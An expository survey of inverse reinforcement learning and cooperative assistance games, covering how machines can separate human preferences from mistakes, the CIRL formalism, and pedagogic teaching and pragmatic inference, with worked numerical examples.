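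The measure of simplicity is easier to attack. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of a person is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express operations like a minus sign in a few symbols. Even a few symbols could matter, since a typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less probable. But a program that looks for the lowest value is no longer than one that looks for the highest, so there is no obvious reason why the explanation in which the person is very bad at getting coffee should be the one penalized.

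Knowing how a person's brain reaches a decision might help us infer what they want. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If her brain ran a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was high, she would want the money. If the program estimated her chance from Bob's confident manner and called when it was low, she would want to flatter him. Both programs make the same move, so we could tell them apart only if we knew which part of the program represents "chance of winning", and finding that out in a brain requires further assumptions.

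People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions that they did not learn by observation alone. A fairly weak assumption may be enough for some purposes. For example, if people take their best action more often than any other, then someone who usually chooses tea over coffee prefers tea. But people sometimes make the same mistake most of the time, and in those cases the assumption is false.

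### How a wrong human model distorts the reward

Some assumption is necessary and none is exactly true, so in practice it matters how much damage a wrong one does. Skalse and Abate analyze this for several standard models, in the favorable case where the machine has unlimited data.

A machine that assumes people are perfectly rational has no guarantee of inferring their preferences correctly if they depart from rationality at all. A machine that uses the Boltzmann-rational model still ranks all policies correctly if its only error is a wrong β. The reason, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that a person with twice the assumed β behaves just like a person with the assumed β who cares twice as much about everything. In the tea example, a wrong β changes how quickly the machine becomes sure, but not which drink it favours. The scale of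 the inferred reward matters when the machine weighs that reward against something else, such as another person's wishes.

If the model has any other error, the machine is no longer guaranteed to rank all policies correctly. It still finds the best policy if the person takes the best actions most often in every situation. For example, someone who always grabs the nearest cup does not meet this condition when that cup holds the wrong drink.

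Any error in the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities, however small, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank policies identically) to 1 (the greatest possible difference), and an error in γ of any size can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

Suppose, for example, that a person's discount factor is 0.9 and the machine assumes 0.91. With a discount factor of 0.91, a gain of 910 today followed by a loss of 1,000 tomorrow is worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so a reward function that attaches this pair of payments to drinking tea fits the person's behaviour exactly as well as one that doesn't. With the person's actual discount factor, the pair is worth 910 − 900 = 10, ten times the difference between tea and coffee. If the error in the discount factor were smaller, larger payments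 would have the same effect.

These theorems describe the worst case over all possible reward functions. A prior that gives very low probability to huge rewards and penalties that cancel out would make this mistake unlikely. Skalse and Abate make a similar concession about their proof that tiny changes in behaviour can correspond to large changes in the inferred reward. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything. A person who takes tea 50.1% of the time and one who takes it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, and neither loses much if the machine confuses them.

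Experimental results are more moderate. According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many models of human irrationality in 2021 and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a less wrong model led to smaller errors. This gives some reason to try to improve the model, though an improvement may not reduce the error in every case.

### Better models of human error

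Findings from psychology can improve the model. Standard methods assume that people discount exponentially, so each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Many experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, in which the first days of delay count for more than later ones, fits people better. Suppose a person values a reward at its size divided by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives, and can have 5 units on one day or 8 the day after. Five days before the first reward is available, the two are worth 5/6 = 0.83 and 8/7 = 1.14, so the person plans to wait for the 8. On the day it is available, they are worth 5 and 8/2 = 4, so the person takes the 5.

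An exponential discounter never changes their mind in this way, so a machine with the standard model must treat one of the choices as a random slip. In 2016 Owain Evans and colleagues built an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into IRL, and Singh and colleagues later did the same for attitudes to risk. A model with hyperbolic discounting can predict both the plan and the change of mind. But the machine still needs an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe to conclude that the plan shows the preference and the change of mind is the error, rather than the reverse.

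Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network on behaviour with known rewards, which removes the need to write down a model of human error. They tested it on simulated robot arms. In one task, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the reward inferred from these gestures covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Robots that imitated the gestures ended up no closer to the goal than they had started.

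The method also worked well when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as each wrong place corresponded to only one right one. Random errors hurt its performance more. A machine that has a model of a person's consistent error can easily infer what that person wants, but a machine that assumes Boltzmann-rationality has more trouble with consistent errors than with random ones. All the known rewards came from simulators, and nobody has a comparable record of what people want across their lives.

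Most models of human choice assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the viewer's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero over time, the machine can do well by treating the viewer's latest choice as the best one. Even then, no method is guaranteed to recover how much more the viewer likes thrillers, because a viewer who has settled on them may behave the same way whether the difference is large or small.

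If the viewer instead keeps choosing in a Boltzmann-rational way while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth, the machine can recover the sizes of the rewards as well. It uses the proportion of times the viewer has chosen each genre, which the early experiments affect less and less as choices accumulate. Here too, the remaining mistakes show how much the viewer cares.

A machine can also estimate preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on language models instructed to act as people with particular priorities. The joint model generally predicted new choices better than a model that assumed perfect decisions based on the intended priorities. It also beat a model that kept those priorities and allowed only for imprecise choices. Better prediction is useful, but it can't show that the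 machine has correctly separated preferences from errors. A tea lover who always chooses correctly and a coffee lover who always chooses wrongly would both pick tea over coffee, so predicting their choices can't distinguish them.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

The machine's hypotheses may also leave out what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) handles this by inferring β along with θ. Normally, β describes how closely the person's choices follow their preferences. Here it also measures how well the machine's hypotheses explain those choices, because someone pursuing a goal outside the hypotheses looks random under all of them.

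Because doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the rewards, Bobu and colleagues first fix the overall size of θ. The machine then keeps a joint probability distribution over θ and β and updates it by Bayes' rule. If every θ fits best with a very low β, this suggests that the machine's list of hypotheses is incomplete.

The paper illustrates this with a robot arm that moves a cup to a table. The robot's hypotheses cover moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot assigns a high probability to the correct θ and a high β. After a real person's shakier demonstration of the same thing, it still favours the correct θ, but with a lower β. In a third demonstration, the person keeps the cup away from their body, which none of the hypotheses cover. The robot's belief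 then spreads almost evenly over every θ, at the lowest values of β.

Whether the robot should then stop and ask for clarification or carry on with its original plan depends on its job. If it plans with its updated belief, it will largely ignore the demonstration, because at β = 0 every action is equally likely under every θ and the belief about θ stays at the prior. An earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), tested the idea with people who physically corrected a robot arm. The robot that accounted for its own lack of understanding learned fewer things that the people had not meant to teach it.

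In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), a person and a robot steer a robotic arm together. When the person heads for a goal the robot has not learned, the robot's estimated confidence, β, stays low and it leaves the steering to the person. Once the robot has learned the new goal, β rises and it starts to help.

Suppose the machine watching the tea drinker considers β = 0 and β = 5 equally likely, and thinks the person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. If the nearest cup holds tea on two mornings and coffee on two, a person who always takes the nearest cup will choose each drink twice. That sequence of choices has a probability of about 1 in 16 if β is 0 and less than 1 in 20,000 if β is 5. The machine correctly becomes more than 99.9% sure that the person is not choosing by drink, but it learns nothing about which drink they prefer, so its belief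 that they prefer tea stays at 50%.

If the nearest cup holds tea on all four mornings, the machine instead becomes 89% sure that β is 5 and 94% sure that the person prefers tea. Bobu and colleagues recognise this limitation, which arises when the person wants something the robot has not considered but one of its hypotheses still explains their behaviour well enough. They expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong explanation that fits. They suggest gathering much more, and more varied, human input, although moving the cups would be enough for the tea drinker.

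## How the assistance game differs from inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only observes the person, so it cannot move the tea drinker's cups. In an assistance game, the machine acts in the same world as the person, who can see what it does. The machine can therefore gather better evidence about the person's preferences, and the person has a reason to provide it.

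### The rules of the game

In full, the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the following parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′ after both have acted in state s
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters
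- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

Hadfield-Menell gives a cooking example in his thesis. A person and a robot prepare either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Θ contains the two recipes, and only the person knows which one to make. The state is the amount of each ingredient prepared so far. Each player can prepare one unit of any ingredient or do nothing, and the reward is 1 once the right dish is ready.

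Play proceeds as follows:

1. A random draw from P₀ fixes the starting state and θ. The person sees both, and the robot sees only the state.
2. Both players look at the current state and choose their actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state with the probabilities in T, and the players return to step 2. θ stays the same throughout.

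In some versions, the players take turns. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a game in which the person moves first at each step and the robot responds.

The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far. The person's policy can depend on these and on θ. The robot's policy cannot depend on past rewards, even though the robot receives them, because they could reveal θ.

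The person and the robot share a reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn whenever doing so is expected to increase that reward overall, even though the rules don't require it. This is the main difference from Alan Fern's hidden-goal model, in which the person's way of acting is fixed. *AssistanceZero* (2025) nevertheless credits both groups of researchers with introducing assistance games.

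### What changes when the person knows about the machine

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What does the machine learn? | A reward function, or probabilities over several | Probabilities over θ |
| What does it do with the result? | The problem ends with the inference | It acts to increase the person's reward |
| Does the person know about the machine? | The method assumes not | Yes, and may act differently as a result |
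| Does learning end before the machine acts? | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Can the machine ask? | No | Yes, if its actions include questions |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate several of these differences with a coffee machine. If someone makes a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches, the robot learns very little. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and warn it about leaving the pot on the hotplate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few undrinkable cups under supervision. Standard IRL doesn't model any of these interactions, because it assumes that the person is simply making coffee.

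In an assistance game, the machine can also learn while it acts, because a single plan can include actions, questions and further actions that depend on the answers. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah described the usual alternative as two separate modules, one that works out what people want and another that acts on the result.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the deeper problem with IRL is its assumption that people behave as if they did not know the robot was watching. Most people would act differently in front of a new robot that was learning from them. They might also want to tell it their goals, but he said that under IRL, speaking to the system only shows it how the person would like it to talk. Jeon and colleagues avoid this by scoring a sentence according to the robot behaviour it leads to, which already assumes that the speaker is thinking about the robot.

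The cooking example shows how much this can affect the inference. Suppose the two recipes are equally likely and the person starts by preparing bread. Someone working alone could start a sandwich with bread or meat, and could start soup with any of the three ingredients. If people choose at random among the ingredients they need, the probability that the person is making a sandwich rises from 50% to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%.

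A person who wants soup and knows that the robot is watching should start with tomatoes, since only soup needs them, and let the robot prepare the bread. If the person starts with bread instead, a robot that expects this strategy can conclude that they want a sandwich. They can then finish either dish in two rounds. If the person had started with meat, the robot might have guessed wrong and they would have needed a third round. An IRL robot cannot make the same inference from bread, because a person working alone needs bread for both dishes.

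### IRL as the best response to an expert

IRL is still the right approach when the person always takes whatever action is best for the task itself, as though no machine were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert". Using IRL is then the machine's best response, meaning the policy that earns the most reward given the person's fixed policy.

A version of the game modelled on apprenticeship has two phases. In the learning phase, the person acts and the robot gathers evidence. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone. If the person is an expert in this sense, the robot knows how the person would behave under each θ, and only θ itself is unknown. The robot's best response is to compute the posterior over θ from the demonstrations, which is Bayesian IRL, and then, since no more evidence will arrive, to follow the best policy for the reward averaged over that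 posterior.

Other IRL methods correspond to other fixed human policies. The Boltzmann-rational model, for instance, describes an expert who makes random errors but still ignores the robot. In Ng and Russell's method, many reward functions fit the expert's behaviour. An assistance-game robot watching a perfect expert would still consider those same functions possible.

An IRL robot therefore responds as well as it can to a person who ignores it, but ignoring the robot may not be the person's best strategy.

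### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer this question with their office-supplies game, this time working out which two items the person should make. As before, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After she makes her two items, the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

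An expert considers only the two items she is making. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if θ is above ½. At exactly ½ all three choices are worth the same, and we can suppose she makes one of each.

The robot's best response follows from these rules. If it sees two staples, θ must be below ½, with an average of ¼. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × ¾ = 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 22.5 for 90 paperclips, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips for the same reason. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for either alternative.

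Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. Her two options compare as follows:

Two staples, then 90 staples from the robot: 92 × 0.51 = 46.92

One of each, then 50 of each from the robot: 51 × 0.49 + 51 × 0.51 = 51

Making one of each lowers the value of her own two items from 1.02 to 1, but raises the value of the robot's batch from 45.9 to 50. The expert's choice is best for the two items but leads the robot to make the wrong batch.

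To find out when she should give up the expert's choice, we can compare the three totals available to her. They are 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), 51 of each, worth 51, and 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. She is indifferent between the staples and the mixture when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446

and between the mixture and the paperclips when

92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554.

Between these two values she should make one of each. The robot's mixed batch alone is better for her once θ passes 4/9, or about 0.444. But just above that point, she gains less from the better batch than she loses by replacing one of her own staples with a paperclip.

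The robot does not need to change its policy in response to hers. When it sees two staples, it now infers that θ lies between 0 and 41/92, and making 90 staples is still best. When it sees one of each, it infers that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of ½, and making the mixed batch is still best. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other.

This proves that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot that expects expert demonstrations. The person had three possible signals, and the expert almost never used one of them. Using that signal adds little on average, because it matters only when θ is close to ½. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and her robot earn 69, and the teacher and her robot earn about 69.3.

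Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly rather than ones that earn the most reward. This would break the robot's assumption that users act to earn the most reward. In the office-supplies game, the mistake does no harm. When the robot sees the user make one of each item, it wrongly infers that θ is exactly ½ but still makes the batch she wants.

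### A larger test on a grid

The same group measured the benefit of teaching in a simulated navigation task. In the learning phase, a simulated person steered the robot around a grid, starting from the centre. In the deployment phase, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward for a square depended on how close it was to each of several landmarks and on θ, a set of weights from −1 to 1 for how much the person liked or disliked being near each one. The robot knew where the landmarks were and inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, a method that assumes a noisy expert.

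One simulated person was an expert, who took the path with the highest reward. The other chose an instructive path by a rule that approximates the best response to an IRL robot:

choose the path τ that maximises φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) adds up how near the path comes to each landmark, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect on average from a person with the true θ. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second, scaled by η, penalizes showing the robot something unrepresentative of θ. In one example with two attractive areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the maximum was. The instructive path visited both areas.

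Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 values of θ at random and tested both kinds of demonstration on each, with 3 landmarks and with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. They also measured how much the inferred rewards differed from the true ones, and how much the paths that the two sets of rewards favoured differed. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages, where lower is better throughout:

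| | Expert, 3 landmarks | Instructive, 3 landmarks | Expert, 10 landmarks | Instructive, 10 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in favoured paths (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 landmarks, the instructive path almost eliminated the regret. With 10, it reduced the regret by nearly three quarters but barely improved the robot's estimate of the rewards. The robot could evidently act fairly well even though its estimate was still far from correct.

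A second experiment varied β, the rationality that the robot attributed to the person. Regret was lowest for intermediate values. At β = 0, the robot learns nothing from any path. If β is very large, the robot expects a perfect path, and many values of θ share the same perfect path, so even a skilled teacher cannot show it which one is correct. At intermediate values, the robot expects some imperfection, so a teacher can convey more about θ.

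The gains are much larger than in the office-supplies game, but they come from a favourable case. The simulated teacher knew θ exactly, knew which algorithm the robot was running, and could calculate what the robot would infer from each path. The experiment shows how much an informed teacher could gain, but it does not show whether real people teach this way.

### Why the machine only needs to remember its belief

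Finding the best pair of policies looks much harder than finding the best policy for one player. In general, when two players cooperate but see different things, each has to consider what the other has seen and believes about them, and so on. Computer scientists call this problem a decentralised POMDP, and the general algorithms for solving it take time that grows doubly exponentially with its size.

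CIRL avoids most of this difficulty because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into an ordinary POMDP with a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ.

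In the kitchen, the coordinator might tell the robot to prepare bread and give the person the rule "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The person wants soup, so they prepare tomatoes. The coordinator wrote the rule, so when it sees the tomatoes, it knows that the person wants soup.

The proof shows that the coordinator can do exactly as well as the two players:

1. The coordinator can copy any pair of policies. The robot's policy uses only what everybody has seen, so the coordinator can work out the robot's next action. The person's policy also depends on θ, but the coordinator can write down what it prescribes for each θ and issue that list as the rule.
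2. The players can copy any coordinator. Both have seen everything the coordinator has seen, so each can work out what the coordinator would say next and follow it without receiving any message.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the state of the world and θ. With 27 possible states of the kitchen and two recipes, there are 27 × 2 = 54 hidden states. For a general decentralised POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

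In any POMDP, a decision-maker can act optimally using only its current probabilities over the hidden state, because they capture everything relevant from the past. In CIRL, the robot can observe the state of the world, so it only needs probabilities over θ. There is therefore always a best pair of policies in which the robot acts on the current state and its belief about θ. If it is 80% sure that its owner loves coffee, it doesn't need to remember whether it learned this from one morning of coffee or a long conversation.

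The person's policy in such a pair depends on θ, on the state and on the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that either player can compute this belief, since both know the prior and have seen the same events. This is hard for a real person, who would have to redo the robot's Bayesian calculations after every move.

The reduction also leaves the coordinator with many choices. With four actions and two recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the person. Each can be paired with any of the robot's four actions, so the coordinator has 64 choices at every step. With ten recipes, it would have more than four million. Later algorithms avoid going through them all.

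### Agreeing on a strategy beforehand

Unless the person is following the rule that the robot has in mind, the robot can't reliably infer from bread that the person wants a sandwich. The proof guarantees this match by having both players copy the same coordinator, which means they must have agreed on a strategy before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming both players this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", although they suggest that the solution could help train people to be better teachers.

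Without an agreement, the players can get stuck with a poor pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves this with a lava example, though the numbers here are invented. Lava is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, with equal probability. The training map has no lava, but it has two equally good routes. Later the robot must either cross a field of lava or avoid it, and avoiding it is worth 0.

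Suppose the person picks a training route at random. The robot learns nothing about lava from the route, so it may as well toss a coin when it reaches the field, and it earns 0 on average. The person has no reason to choose the route differently, because the robot ignores it, so neither can do better by changing only their own policy.

If the person and the robot had agreed that the left route means "lava is good" and the right route means "lava is bad", the robot would cross the lava exactly when it should and earn 5 on average. The opposite code would work just as well. But if the person uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot crosses exactly when lava is bad and earns −5 on average, which is worse than deciding by coin toss.

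IRL is less vulnerable to errors than the optimal solution to the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that people could in principle use a robot's training maze to spell out their whole reward function in binary, ignoring the maze itself. But if the robot decoded the message wrongly, there would be no limit to how badly it might behave, and some small errors in decoding would make it do the opposite of what the person wanted. Although ordinary demonstrations carry far less information, they rely only on people being able to do roughly what they want, and people's mistakes tend to be smaller when more is at stake.

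Players who meet repeatedly may be able to coordinate without agreeing on a full strategy first. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many rounds. In each round the person sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward, which is feedback that a CIRL robot does not have.

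In this method, the person uses the preferences seen so far to plan good policies for both players, then follows the person's half of the plan. The plan rarely changes, so the assistant has time to learn by trial and error how to respond. Together they are guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on.

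If the players start with a shared code that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds instead of its three-quarters power. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 100 instead of 1,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% in every such game, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP, which few computer scientists believe.

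The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, so the two players no longer need to agree on every signal in advance. However, the person still has to follow a prescribed algorithm and plan for both players, which most people don't do when they make coffee in front of a robot.

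## Teaching the machine and reading people's signals

The quickest way to do a task is not always the best way to show someone what the task is. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with three blocks on a table. The green and red blocks are close together and the blue one is further away. A teacher wants to show that blue belongs next to green. Moving the blue block achieves this, but it also brings blue close to red, so a learner can't tell which neighbour mattered. A better teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

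A pedagogic teacher chooses actions partly to inform the learner. A pragmatic learner interprets the teacher's actions with that purpose in mind. In a simulated block-stacking task where both teacher and learner were programs, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that this combination made learning faster and goals less ambiguous, especially when the teacher gave few demonstrations.

### Do people teach like this?

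Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested this with 60 people who moved a marker across a grid to a goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points, and the players knew which were safe. One group played for points. The other group also knew that someone else would watch their moves, use what they learned on a different grid and add to the players' bonuses.

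The first group took efficient routes. The second group crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back over tiles they had already visited (1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the first group). Both groups earned about the same. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes nobody is teaching, learned the rewards better from the second group.

People also change their behavior to teach machines. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People who knew that their answers would train an AI proposer changed them to make it propose fair splits, even when they would not benefit. They continued to answer this way in a later session, after learning that their answers no longer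 trained anything. A machine that treated these answers as ordinary behavior would misjudge how people normally respond to offers.

### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe teaching and interpretation as four levels, each responding to the one before. Let b(θ) be the robot's belief before the person moves. Let Q(a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward if the person does a_H, the robot does a_R, and both know θ from then on.

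1. The person ignores the robot. V(a_H; θ) is the value of an action to someone working alone, and the person is Boltzmann-rational:

   P₀(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β V(a_H; θ))

2. The literal robot assumes that the person is ignoring it. It updates its belief and tends to choose the action with the higher expected reward, with a rationality parameter β_R of its own:

   b₁(θ | a_H) ∝ P₀(a_H | θ) b(θ)

   P₁(a_R | a_H) ∝ exp(β_R Σ b₁(θ | a_H) Q(a_H, a_R; θ)), summing over θ

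3. The pedagogic person anticipates the literal robot's response and takes it into account:

   P₂(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β Σ P₁(a_R | a_H) Q(a_H, a_R; θ)), summing over a_R

4. The pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under its new belief:

   b₃(θ | a_H) ∝ P₂(a_H | θ) b(θ)

At the third level, the person wants the task done well and informs the robot only because doing so helps. The paperclip maker who made one of each item reasoned this way.

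### A ceiling on literal inference

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac apply the four levels to a building task. A person and a robot take turns placing four blocks, and only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

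Someone who wants the low shape and ignores the robot will put the third block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, and so puts it at the side half the time. If b is the robot's prior probability that the person wants the low shape, then after seeing a block at the side the literal robot's posterior is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

The formula already assumes a person who never makes a mistake. The ½ comes from a tie between two actions, so assuming a more rational person cannot raise the posterior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. More generally, if an action is one of k best actions for the true goal and one of m best actions for the only rival goal, where m is at least k, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When k and m are equal, the action does not change the literal robot's belief.

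Suppose the person wants the low shape and b is 0.2. After a block at the side, the robot's probability for the low shape rises only to one third. It therefore puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot rules out the low shape and puts the last block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The same happens whenever b is below ⅓, because the ceiling is then below ½. Neither of the person's two moves can stop the robot from building the wrong shape. (The model leaves out other ways to object, such as saying "no" or putting a block somewhere useless.)

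A pedagogic person thinks about what the literal robot will do next. Suppose this imagined robot has β_R = 1, so it sometimes picks the worse action. With b = 0.2, the formulas give a 34% chance that it follows a side block with another side block, and a 12% chance that it follows a top block with another top block. The person can then expect these totals:

| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
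| Wants the low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now prefers to put the block on top, because that makes the robot less likely to spoil the shape. The two goals therefore have different best actions, so a pragmatic robot can read a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the low shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot's probability for the low shape goes from 20% to 100% in one step, and the robot puts the last block at the side.

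### When one step is enough

The robot can infer what the person wants in one step only if the person is close to perfectly rational. In this example, the pragmatic robot's probability for the low shape reaches 95% if the person's β is 10 and 71% if it is 5. If β is 1, the probability reaches only 31%, and the robot still builds the tall shape.

The signal also depends on the imagined literal robot making occasional mistakes. If that robot always took its best action, it would complete the tall shape after either move. Someone who wanted the tall shape would again be indifferent, and the difference between the two goals would disappear. For that person, raising β_R from 1 to 5 cuts the advantage of the top block from 0.44 to 0.07. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below ⅓, the person's β has to grow exponentially with β_R to keep the signal clear. In their algorithm, the designer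 chooses β_R, but real people may picture the robot differently.

They prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game if the game is "action-separable". This requires that no pedagogic best action for one goal is also best for another, so a game with two actions and three goals cannot qualify. The pair must also be able to signal the goal and still earn as much as they would have if the robot had known it all along. The block game meets both conditions, since the pair can earn the full 2 points for either shape. The paperclip game fails the second, because the person gave up a little value on her own items to teach the robot.

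The only test is a simulation of this block game, with two shapes and two moves. It confirms the calculation for a range of priors and values of β, but no people took part.

### Waiting as a signal

The idea comes from an earlier paper that Fernández Fisac wrote at Berkeley. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, did not stop at a fixed number of levels. They looked for a human policy and a robot interpretation that fit each other:

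P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | θ) b(θ)

Here Q is the best total the pair can expect given the robot's belief b, and it depends on the new belief b′. The two formulas therefore depend on each other, so the method solves them together, working backwards from the end of the task. Malik and colleagues later found a faster way to do this.

In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot given the same actions fails to work out the recipe.

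With four possible recipes, Fisac and colleagues compared the pragmatic–pedagogic pair with a literal robot and a person who ignored its beliefs. The table gives the percentage of meals that came out right:

| Person's rationality | Literal pair | Pragmatic–pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

These simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, which favours the pragmatic robot. A signal can also have more than one consistent meaning, as the choice of training route does in the lava example. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's levels help to choose between these meanings because they start from what an action would mean if the person were working alone.

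A person's words can further narrow down what they want. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) extends this kind of inference to requests such as "Can you pass me the red key?" It uses an approximate solution, partly because exact ones may assume more strategic skill than people have.

### When people are not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They prove that the four possible pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

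1. pragmatic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, person who ignores it
4. pragmatic robot, person who ignores it

The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. A pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who ignores the robot does. The literal robot is the best response to a person who ignores it, so that pair does at least as well as the same person with a pragmatic robot. Mistaking a teacher for someone who is just doing the task is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake.

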